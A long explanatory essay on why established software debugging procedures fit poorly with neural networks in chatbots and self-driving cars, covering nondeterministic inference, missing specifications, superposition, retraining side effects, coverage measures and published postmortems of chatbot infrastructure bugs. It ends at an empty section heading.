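# The lack of established debugging methods for large language models and self-driving cars

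## What debugging means in ordinary software

Debugging means finding and fixing the cause of a computer system's wrong behaviour. Programmers have a known procedure for debugging ordinary software. Critics of artificial intelligence say that there is no agreed procedure for debugging a chatbot or a self-driving car, and that claims about the reliability of these systems are therefore hard to verify.

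In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of written instructions. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, told a seminar in November 2017 that such systems are "hard to debug, revise, and verify", according to MIT IDE's *Gary Marcus Probes AI's Limitations* (2017). His critique of neural networks, *Deep Learning* (2018), cites Peter Norvig of Google for the view that machine learning lacks the incrementality, transparency and debuggability of classical programming. Marcus also allowed in 2018 that opacity might not matter much if a system were robust and self-contained enough. In *When AI Goes Awry*, an older trade article in Semiconductor Engineering, Norman Chang of the engineering-software firm ANSYS called debugging "an open area of research". These statements are old by the standards of the field and may no longer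 hold, depending on what researchers have built since.

### Faults, failures and causes

In everyday speech, "bug" means both a mistake in a program and the trouble it causes, but debugging requires separate words for the two. A failure is observably wrong behaviour, such as a list printed in the wrong order or a car driving past a stop sign without stopping. A fault is the defect that causes the failure, and it can be in the code, data, training or design.

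In *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs*, the computer scientist Andreas Zeller describes how a fault becomes a failure. A programmer puts a fault into the code, and some input makes the program execute the faulty code. This corrupts the program's state, meaning the values it holds in memory at that moment, and the corrupted state reaches the output as a failure. A program with no visible failures can still contain faults, because its inputs may never make it execute the faulty line, or a later step may overwrite the wrong value before anyone sees it.

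Zeller starts from the usual definition of a cause as an earlier event without which the effect would not have occurred. Taken literally, this makes the existence of electricity a cause of every software crash, so he looks for the smallest difference between the situation in which the failure occurs and the closest situation in which it does not. The root cause of a failure is the fault or decision without which the failure would not have happened. A regression is something that worked before a change and fails after it.

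### The procedure on a small example

Zeller's textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging* works through a short program that should sort the numbers a user types after the program's name. Given 11 and 14, it prints "0 11" instead of "11 14". Finding and removing the fault takes five steps: reproduce, localise, explain, repair and retest.

To reproduce the failure, the programmer runs the program again on the same two numbers and gets the same wrong output. This is easy here, but every later step depends on it, because a programmer who cannot reliably reproduce a failure cannot tell whether a change has fixed it.

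Fault localisation means narrowing down which part of the system contains the fault. The stray zero could come from the code that reads the numbers, the code that sorts them or the code that prints them. Zeller uses a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its values. Just before printing, the first item in the list is already 0, so the printing code did not cause the failure. Just before sorting, the list should contain two numbers and its recorded size should be 2. Instead, the sorting routine receives 11, 14 and 0, with a size of 3, so the error occurs before sorting begins. Zeller then sets the size to 2 by hand and lets the program continue, and it prints the right answer.

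The size is wrong because the program takes it from the variable `argc`, which counts the words on the command line, including the program's own name. Two numbers therefore give a size of three. The sorting routine reads a 0 from the memory cell just past the end of the list and moves it to the front. The program then prints only the first two of the three values, so the output has an extra 0 and is missing the 14. If the neighbouring cell had held 99, the output would have been correct and the fault could easily have gone unnoticed.

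The repair replaces `argc` with `argc - 1` in one line. It also completes the proof that the old expression caused the failure, since the failure occurs with that expression and disappears with the new one. A suspected cause is not confirmed until someone has made such a change and seen the failure go away.

After a repair, the programmer reruns the input that failed, then the inputs that worked before, in case the repair has caused a regression. Zeller points out that the experiment proves only what caused this one failure, and the program might contain other faults.

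Inspecting values one by one is slow in a large program, so programmers often find a bug by repeatedly halving the places it could be. If a file of ten thousand lines crashes a program, they delete half of it and try again, and keep going until only a few lines remain that still cause the crash. *Fighting regressions with git bisect* (Couder, 2009) describes a command that applies the same idea to a program's history in Git, a system that records every change to a body of code. The user names one version that works and one that fails. The command picks a version near the middle, the user tests it, and the result rules out about half of the remaining changes. In a demonstration on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, 10,928 revisions remained after the first test, with an estimated 14 or so steps to go. The next two tests cut the number to 5,480 and then 2,740. The search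 ends at a single change, which is usually small enough to read.

Halving requires almost no understanding of the program, but it does require a test that reliably passes or fails. If the sorting program had once worked, a programmer could have searched its history and found the change that introduced the wrong count before anyone knew why the count was wrong.

### What the procedure relies on

The example goes smoothly because five conditions hold.

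- There is a specification, a statement of what the system should do that is precise enough to test against. "Print the numbers in ascending order" settles at once that "0 11" is wrong. Where no formal specification exists, Zeller writes, "there are no errors, only surprises", and programmers have to decide whether they want the surprise.
- Runs are repeatable. Proving a cause takes at least two runs, one with the suspected cause and one without it, and nothing else may differ between them. Where timing or chance affects a program, programmers can record a run and replay it.
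- People can test the parts alone. Zeller gives a second example, a sorting function that turns 2, 1, 3 into 3, 1, 2. It handles the list containing only 3 correctly but turns 1, 3 into 3, 1. The helper function that inserts 1 into the list containing 3 puts it at the wrong end, so the search stops at one line of the helper. This works because each function has an input and an output that a person can judge.
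- Repairs stay local. Subtracting one from the count changes what the sorting routine receives. A programmer can look up every other line that uses the value and see whether the change affects it.
- Programmers can rerun a test suite, a stored collection of inputs with their correct results, after every change.

Trained neural networks put each of these conditions in doubt, which is the technical core of the critics' claim.

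Ordinary software does not fully meet them either. Programmers seldom have a specification that covers every intermediate value in a run, and the search for a fault can be enormous. Zeller shows a memory snapshot from a widely used compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) with 42,991 variables and 44,290 references between them. A single run passes through millions or billions of such states. In the early 2000s, he also complained that programmers lacked method, keeping their hypotheses and experiments in their heads, and that finding a fault was as laborious as it had been fifty years before.

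Couder notes that full test coverage of a program with *N* configurations, *M* changes and *T* tests takes *N* × *M* × *T* test runs, and that all three numbers grow with the software. Twenty configurations, a thousand changes and five hundred tests require ten million runs. Even if every run passed, the program could still fail on untested inputs. Couder reports that Linux developers set aside more than 80% of each release cycle for testing candidate versions and dealing with bugs, especially regressions. He also cites a 2002 study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which estimated that software errors cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year and found that more than half of them were discovered only late in development or after sale.

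When a failure matters enough and someone can reproduce it, a programmer following the established procedure can usually trace it to particular lines of code and show by experiment that those lines caused it. The procedure does not guarantee that the software as a whole will be reliable.

### Written code and trained weights

Chatbots and self-driving cars both contain a great deal of ordinary software, to which all of this applies, but they also contain neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation that passes numbers through successive layers, and its weights are the numbers that determine what it computes. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples, scores its outputs and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. Engineers write the training program and choose the examples, but they do not write the weights. Marcus observes in *Deep Learning* that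 a programmer can give a variable a readable name such as "last_character_typed", whereas developers can identify a network's parameters only by their position, as a certain node in a certain layer.

A chatbot is built around a large language model, a neural network trained on text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers usually train the model further on examples of good answers and on judgements of which answers are better. Software written by programmers assembles the model's input, including the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and the conversation so far, and selects each new token from the probabilities that the model computes. This software may also search documents or block certain outputs.

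The written part grows when the model acts as an AI agent, working over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research prototype whose central loop takes only 18 lines. In each round, the model chooses a tool, and the loop runs it and adds the result to the agent's memory. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its limit. Commercial agents have far more code around such a loop. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, had more than 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files when the company accidentally published its code in March 2026, according to Infobae's opinion column *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). The column cites a university study which estimated that 98.4% of this code was infrastructure around a simple loop.

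This outer layer checks permissions, loads project notes, asks the user to confirm certain actions and keeps a log. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes it as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and settings always lead to the same decisions, which engineers can replay. They can debug it like any other program. But the layer's size doesn't reliably indicate what share of an agent's failures it causes, because the model still chooses the next tool and writes the text or code that the user asked for.

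An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drive a vehicle without a human at the controls. In a modular design, a perception module identifies objects and their positions using data from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A prediction module estimates where those objects will move, a planner chooses a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking. Perception depends heavily on trained networks, control is mostly written code, and prediction and planning can combine the two. An end-to-end driving network replaces most of this chain with one trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to inspect.

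### Three places where a failure can start

A failure in such a system can start in the written code. A chatbot's software might cut off the end of a long document before the model receives it, or a car's software might attach the wrong time to a camera image. The network then computes from bad input, and the five-step procedure can find the fault in the code.

A fault can also start in the training data or the objective, the score that training is meant to improve. A model trained on many texts that repeat a false claim is likely to repeat it. Rob Aitken of the chip designer Arm told Semiconductor Engineering that whatever biases go into the input set "pop right out the output". If the people who rate answers prefer confident ones, training will favour confident answers whether or not they are right.

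Finally, the failure can come from the learned weights, even when the code works as intended and every training example is correct. Marcus describes a small case in *Deep Learning*. In 1997 he trained simple networks to return whatever number they received, a task that takes one line of ordinary code. He wrote the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. They then returned the even numbers from training and some new even numbers correctly, but failed on every odd number. Given 15, for example, a network returned 14. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so training had never required the networks to output a 1 in the last place.

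One could equally blame the data, which contained no odd numbers. Marcus blames the networks' inability to extrapolate beyond their training examples, and reports that neither adding units or layers nor training earlier on odd numbers in a different context helped. His networks had at most three layers, so the result does not show what current systems can do. But it shows that a fault can be hard to assign to one place even when the system is tiny and the right answer is obvious. When a chatbot gives the wrong date for a treaty, the user sees the same sentence whether the software dropped a line from a document, the training texts contained the error, or the weights combined correct facts wrongly.

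## Why trained networks do not fit the debugging procedure

To find out why a chatbot gave the wrong date for a treaty, an engineer would first try to get the same wrong answer again, as Zeller does with his sorting program. Even this step can fail with a language model, and the later steps run into other obstacles. Engineers can remove some of these obstacles by accepting trade-offs, but others are inherent in the kinds of tasks people give to neural networks.

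### Getting the same answer twice

Chatbots choose their words partly at random. The software around the model draws each token according to the model's probabilities. If the right year has a probability of 97% and a wrong one 3%, about three users in a hundred will read the wrong year. The draws come from a random number generator that produces the same series whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed, so engineers who control the software can store the seed and repeat the draws. They can also set the temperature, which controls how random the draws are, to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable token.

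At temperature zero, identical prompts ought to give identical answers, but often they don't. The reason lies in how computers add. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits and rounds after each step, so the order of addition can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, gives an extreme case:

```
(0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 = 0
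0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) = 0.1
```

In the first line, 0.1 is lost to rounding because it is too small to change a number as large as 10^20. In the second, the two large numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1.

A language model adds up thousands of products for each value it computes, and its software splits these sums into parts so that many processors can work at once. The split depends on the size of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The order of addition for the same prompt can therefore differ between busy and quiet hours, which can slightly change the results. *LLM-42* (2026) describes how these small differences carry over from layer to layer and from token to token. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can swap their ranking, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), and the model then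 continues a different text.

A common explanation for the varying outputs was that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. He counters this with a short test in which multiplying the same two matrices repeatedly on a graphics processor gives exactly the same numbers every time. The calculation is therefore repeatable for a fixed batch, but the batch varies with other users' traffic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) likewise separates the random draws from the effects of the batch, since storing the seed repeats the draws but does not fix the batch. Zeller's proof of a cause requires two runs that differ in only one respect, which someone rerunning a prompt on a shared server cannot arrange.

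He measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a large model whose weights anyone can download. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". He then replaced the addition routines with versions whose order does not depend on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical.

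The repeatable method is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with a partly optimised repeatable version. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported building the method into SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. A developer who runs a model in-house can now get repeatable results by accepting the slower speed, whereas a customer of a commercial chatbot depends on what the provider offers. The repeatability applies only to one exact wording. An extra comma in the prompt starts a new calculation, and a developer who repeats the old one perfectly still does not learn how often the error follows similar questions.

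### How many reruns a rare failure needs

When runs do vary, engineers have to debug statistically. If a failure occurs in 1% of runs, the chance that *n* runs all avoid it is 0.99^*n*, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. An engineer therefore needs 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure even once. For a failure that occurs in one run per thousand, the number is 2,995.

The same arithmetic applies after a repair. If the repaired system completes 299 runs without a failure, the engineer can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. Showing that a change has cut the rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs of each version, with the usual statistical conventions of a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

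Searching by halving is also less reliable when failures are intermittent. The demonstration of `git bisect` on the Linux kernel needed about 14 further steps, each with a clear pass or fail. If a failure appears in only 1% of runs, a faulty version still has a 5% chance of passing a step of 299 runs. If seven of the 14 versions contain the fault, the chance of catching it in all seven is 0.95^7, or about 70%, so roughly three searches in ten would end at the wrong change. These figures assume that the runs are independent and the failure rate is constant, but shifting server load may make either assumption false. Running 299 trials per step is much easier with prompts than with a real car, which would have to approach the same junction 299 times.

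### "A pedestrian" and "a helpful answer"

To reproduce a failure, engineers must be able to recognize it as a failure. For the sorting program, a one-line specification was enough. In IEEE Spectrum's *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*, Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who works with the car industry, contrasts this with machine learning, where "you don't know how to write the requirements".

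Defining a pedestrian as "a person on foot" leaves out someone crossing the road in a wheelchair or a worker halfway out of a manhole, while a definition based on shape would wrongly include a mannequin in a shop window. The network also receives only numbers for the brightness and colour of pixels, so a testable definition would have to state which of the countless possible grids of numbers show a pedestrian. Anyone who could write that rule could program it directly, without training a network.

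Developers therefore supply examples instead of a definition, and many different rules fit the same examples. Koopman imagines a team that trains a car to avoid pedestrians by having people in orange safety shirts stand around. The network may learn to recognise arms and legs or orange shirts, and the training score is the same either way. IEEE Spectrum reports that Google researchers found that a network recognised dumbbells only in pictures where an arm was attached.

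People who judge example answers may disagree about which ones are helpful. When a user asks whether two medicines are safe together, one rater might prefer a one-line warning, another a full explanation, and a third a referral to a pharmacist. The best answer may depend on who is asking, which the chatbot often doesn't know. Raters can judge an answer after reading it, but their past judgments don't determine in advance what the best answer to a new question would be.

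Partial specifications are easier to write. A test can require that a chatbot's output be valid computer code, or that a car stop before the line at a red light. A test can also compare two outputs when the correct one is unknown. For example, a car's steering should hardly change when the camera image gets slightly darker. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports a violation in a network built to Nvidia's DAVE-2 design, which turns camera images into steering angles. The network correctly steered left on one image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a darker copy.

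Pei and colleagues found likely errors by running several networks on the same image. If one steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the image first. But networks with the same gap in their training data can give the same wrong answer, and this method misses those errors.

The lack of a specification matters more for some tasks than for others. Marcus's networks had a perfect specification because they only had to return the number they received. A model that writes mathematical proofs for a program to check also has one. The specification is missing for tasks where people can recognise a good result but can't define it, which include most conversation and much of driving.

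### Behaviours that share the same units

Once an engineer can repeat a failure, the next task is to find which part of the system contains the fault. Zeller could halt his program just before sorting and see that the list's size was 3 instead of 2. An engineer who has a network's weights can also halt it halfway and print any number in the calculation. But if a certain unit has the value 0.87, nobody knows what the value should have been.

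One reason is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and must pass on to later layers whether an image contains a pedestrian, a cyclist or snow. If each feature had its own unit, the layer could represent only two of them. Training can instead give each feature a pattern across both units: (1, 0) for a pedestrian, (−0.5, 0.87) for a cyclist and (−0.5, −0.87) for snow. Drawn as arrows, these patterns are 120 degrees apart.

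To read a feature, the next layer multiplies each of the two unit values by the matching number in that feature's pattern, adds the products and replaces a negative sum with zero. If the image contains only a cyclist, the cyclist reading is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The pedestrian reading is (−0.5 × 1) + (0.87 × 0) = −0.5, which becomes 0.

| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Pedestrian reading | Cyclist reading | Snow reading |
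|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Snow | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Two units can represent all three features as long as the features appear one at a time. When a pedestrian and a cyclist appear together, both readings drop to 0.5, and a later layer that responds only above 0.6 will not respond to either. An engineer who tests each feature separately will find nothing wrong. Inspecting unit 1 does not help either, because it is part of all three patterns. Switching it off removes the pedestrian reading and lowers the cyclist and snow readings from 1 to 0.75.

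Measurements on real networks are consistent with this kind of sharing but do not prove it. Pei and colleagues assumed that each neuron, or unit, tends to extract its own feature, but in their small digit-recognising network of 268 neurons, an image activated about 84, and two images of different digits had about 46 active neurons in common. Some of that overlap may come from strokes that different digits share. Interpretability researchers have since separated some readable features from the mixture in much larger models, so the obstacle depends partly on the available tools.

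Engineers can also look for the fault by examining the network's inputs. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes a case from 1991, when Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon, was teaching a computer to steer a Humvee. A camera recorded the road while he drove for a few minutes, a small neural network learned to match his steering, and then he let the network drive. This worked until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel.

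Pomerleau could not find the reason by reading the network, so he showed it many different images and recorded how it responded. He eventually discovered that its steering depended on the grass along the roadside, which was missing at the bridge. His experiments resemble Zeller's search for the smallest difference between a failing and a working situation, except that the difference was in the image instead of the program's memory. Pomerleau found a cause that anyone can understand, but he did not identify a particular weight to correct.

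Varying the input can confirm a suspicion about how a network treats grass or, in Koopman's example, orange shirts, but someone has to have the suspicion first. Koopman says there is "an infinite number of things" that a network might have picked up in training.

### Repairs that spread

The one-line repair to the sorting program changed only the behavior it was meant to fix, but a small calculation shows why repairs made by training often change other behavior too. Suppose a model has two inputs, each with a weight of 1, and it multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results. For the inputs (1, 0), it correctly returns 1. For (1, 1), it returns 2, but the right answer is 3.

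More training on the failing example alone raises both weights equally, because both contributed to the output, and stops when each reaches 1.5. The model now correctly returns 3 for (1, 1), but it returns 1.5 for (1, 0), where it used to return the correct answer, 1. Training on both examples together would have found the weights 1 and 2, which give the correct answer in both cases. Developers therefore usually mix old examples with the new ones when they retrain. This protects the behaviour that those examples represent, but other behaviour may still change.

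In a 2015 paper on maintaining machine-learning systems, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google summed up the problem as "changing anything changes everything". They applied this to inputs and training settings as well as weights. If a team removes one input or adjusts a setting, training changes the importance of all the remaining inputs.

The phrase is not literally true, since the two-weight model returns 0 for the inputs (1, −1) both before and after the repair. But in a model with billions of weights, nobody can list in advance which outputs a repair will change. Model editing changes selected weights directly in an attempt to keep the effect of a repair narrow.

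### Equal scores, different behaviour

Retraining also complicates debugging because the same code and data do not always produce the same faults. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines chance details such as the starting weights. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, which shared most of their training but differed in the last stage.

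On ImageNet, a standard photo collection, all copies of a model scored almost the same. The researchers then stress-tested the copies on distorted versions of the same photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of familiar objects photographed in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test | ResNet-50, 50 copies | BiT, 30 copies |
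|---|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated photographs as on the standard test, so one copy might score 15% and another 25%. A copy's standard score barely predicted its score on pixelated photographs. On ObjectNet, scores varied only about twice as much as on the standard test for ResNet-50, but about five times as much for BiT.

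D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification. Many sets of weights are equally good as judged by the training data and the score, and which one the developers get depends on chance. They also found underspecification outside photo collections. Ten copies of a network that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal scans differed only in the random start of their final training stage. Their accuracy varied more on scans from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies were almost equally well calibrated on the four familiar camera types, but their calibration differed clearly on the new one.

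A second kind of fault comes from the training data but looks similar from outside. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer network that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the suspicious spots before photographing them. The ink did predict cancer in those photographs, so every well-trained copy of the network should learn to rely on it. Retraining with a new seed therefore offers a rough diagnosis. The data is probably at fault if the failure appears in every copy, and underspecification is more likely if it appears in only some. This test takes an afternoon with a small classifier, but few companies will train a large language model twice to run it.

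The seed causes the difference in Zeller's sense, since changing it changes the behaviour. But no seed is wrong, so there is nothing in it to correct. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing separately for every behaviour that matters in use, which again requires someone to have thought of each one. Their models date from 2020 and are small by current standards. The problem persisted in BiT, the stronger of their two image classifiers, but the experiment cannot show how far it affects today's models.

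### How much of a network the tests have reached

If the effects of a repair are hard to predict, programmers depend heavily on the test suite. They judge a suite partly by its code coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests execute, because tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never execute.

For a neural network this number is useless, because every input passes through the same few lines of code. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs were enough to reach 100% code coverage in all 15 networks they examined. They proposed neuron coverage instead:

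neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test input) ÷ (all neurons)

By this measure, with a threshold of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same ten inputs covered only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons in three driving networks. The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75.

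Pei and colleagues' program, DeepXplore, searches for inputs that both make similar networks disagree and activate neurons that earlier tests missed. It starts from an ordinary image and repeatedly makes small changes towards both goals. Starting from 2,000 images, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each of the three driving networks. The team also retrained three small digit recognisers on 100 of the generated images, which raised the recognisers' accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points more than adding other kinds of images did.

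DeepXplore clearly finds failures, but neuron coverage may not be the reason. When Pei and colleagues switched off the coverage goal in three trials on handwritten digits, the program found more disagreements, for example 871 instead of 776. They argue that the inputs it finds with the goal switched on are more varied, and that many near-identical failures with one root cause are worth little. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argued that in work of this kind, the failures researchers credited to coverage probably came from the deliberate search for confusing inputs.

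Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on a larger scale. They generated 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images for eight networks, aiming to raise neuron coverage. Only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive link between coverage and the number of defects found, while 33 showed a negative one. They counted a defect whenever a tiny artificial change to an image fooled the network, but most failures in use arise in other ways. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) used natural images and found no correlation between coverage and faults. The variety of the images was a better guide to faults.

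To run that comparison, Aghababaeyan and colleagues had to decide what counts as one fault. In written code, a hundred failures may come from one bad line. The researchers call the notion of a fault in neural networks "elusive", so they estimated the number of faults by grouping similar misclassified images and assuming that each group had one cause.

Later measures also have problems. Neural Coverage, introduced in 2023, replaces the threshold with the spread (variance) of the neurons' values. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that this number can fall when testers add tests. If two inputs give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs that give 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one. The inventors had suggested ignoring any test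 that lowers the number, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues measured drops of up to 10.42% from reordering alone. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop.

### Boiten's argument

Eerke Boiten, professor of cyber security at De Montfort University, brings together most of these difficulties in an essay for BCS, the British professional body for computing. Boiten attributes them to "foundational reasons (rather than any temporary technology deficit)" and concludes that such systems have no place in serious applications. The technical reasons can be judged separately from that conclusion.

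Boiten's main point concerns compositionality, the property that people can understand a whole system from the meaning of its parts and how they fit together. This property lets programmers build, check and reuse parts separately. Boiten writes that a neural network's behaviour is emergent: each neuron follows an exact formula, but the formulas and connections do little to explain what the whole network will do. He infers that networks have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to their function.

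This is largely right about how engineers work today, but it is too strong as a claim about what networks contain. The individual units in the two-unit layer above look meaningless, yet the layer has three directions that are clear to anyone who knows where to look, and interpretability research has found comparable structure in real models. Many complete systems also have parts that engineers can test alone, such as the perception module of a modular self-driving car. Boiten himself accepts neural networks as components where the surrounding system can reliably detect their errors.

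Boiten also argues that the range of possible inputs is too large to test exhaustively. The same is true of a function that adds two 64-bit numbers, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs. Programmers trust such a function after a few tests because they can read the code and because inputs that follow the same path through it tend to succeed or fail together. Aghababaeyan and colleagues explain that the second reason does not apply to neural networks, where an imperceptible change to an image can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Boiten's conclusion holds because passing a test on one input is weak evidence about similar inputs, rather than because of the number of possible inputs.

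He says that, because of randomness, one correct answer shows only that the system can answer correctly, not that it usually will. Developers can deal with that objection by running the system repeatedly and measuring how often it answers correctly, and Thinking Machines Lab has shown that they can remove all the variation at temperature zero.

He rejects coverage on the grounds that the entire system takes part in every computation. This is not true of every current model. Qwen3-235B, for example, uses only about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights for any given token. But the studies of neuron coverage still support his doubt, because testers have so far learned little about where the faults are from knowing which neurons a test activates.

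He also argues that no one can ever be confident in the result, simply because human correction is tiny compared with the effort of the original training. This argument is weak, because the repair to the sorting program was also tiny compared with the program, and its size had no bearing on whether it worked.

Boiten's final objection is that retraining doesn't keep a repair local and that regression testing is "not possible". The two-weight model supports the claim about retraining, but regression testing is possible, because developers can store prompts or driving scenes and run them again after every change. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* lists regression suites among the routine uses of temperature-zero output. Such a suite gives weaker assurance than it would for written code, because each test is less informative, and it must be run many times where outputs vary. It can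 still catch regressions in the cases it includes, and a larger suite catches more.

Most of what Boiten lists is therefore a matter of degree that better tools or more computing time can improve, but they cannot supply the missing specification. He notes that many of these systems grew out of image analysis, where people had failed to write down what they knew and so had to teach by example. No debugging tool will supply a complete definition of a helpful answer, because people do not agree on one. This limit comes from the task rather than the network, since programmers who wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would also have no full definition of a pedestrian to test it against. After a failure, though, they could at least read the rule they had used.

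## Tracing a chatbot's error to its software or its training

Engineers can debug the code around a language model like any other program, but noticing that the code has failed is often the hardest part. A chatbot's answers vary and are sometimes wrong even when its software works correctly, so a bug that makes a few more of them wrong can go unnoticed for weeks.

### Bugs in the software around Claude

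This happened to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in 2025. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers between August and early September.

One was in the routing software, which decides which server handles a request. From 5 August, it sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, but on 29 August a routine change to how the servers share their load made the misrouting more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the software tended to send follow-up messages to the same server.

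On 25 August, engineers applied a faulty setting to servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai characters could appear in the middle of an English answer. The engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

The hardest bug to find was exposed when engineers removed a workaround for another one. In December 2024, they noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. They added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. Parts of the calculation used different levels of precision and could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens.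 For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The outcome depended on which operations had run beforehand and whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually isolated a short piece of code that failed on TPUs but gave the right result on ordinary processors, the kind of small difference Zeller looks for. They confirmed the bug in the model Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where they reversed the change as a precaution. They also replaced the approximate method with an exact one. Anthropic published the share of affected requests only for the routing bug.

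The company's tests did not detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small faults are also hard to detect in noisy scores. If a fault ruins 0.8% of answers, a model that normally gets 80% right loses about 0.6 points, while on a test of 500 questions chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.8 points. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms. The first complaints, in early August, looked like the usual variation in feedback. The company opened an investigation late that month, only after the complaints persisted and grew in number.

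Claude Code had similar trouble in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the model. On 4 March, developers shortened the model's default reasoning to save time, then reversed the change after users objected. On 26 March, they released a change that was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made it delete reasoning again on every later turn, so the model kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug passed code reviews and several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and developers took over a week to find the root cause.

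The remaining change was an instruction in the system prompt that limited the length of the model's messages. Weeks of testing had shown no regression. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines of the system prompt to measure the effect of each one, and one test showed a 3% drop in performance. This is traditional fault localisation, and it works because a system prompt is a short text that people can read and cut.

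Outsiders can sometimes measure such a decline. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away (InfoQ, 2026). She could document the symptoms from her logs, but finding the causes required access to Anthropic's own code.

Researchers are also trying to automate this work. *Ekka* (2026) presents a tool for diagnosing silent errors, which degrade a model's output without producing an error message. The tool uses differential debugging, which compares a faulty run with a correct one to find where they diverge. For example, it diagnosed an error in SGLang that developers can fix by adding a missing normalisation step.

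### Mistakes in the training program

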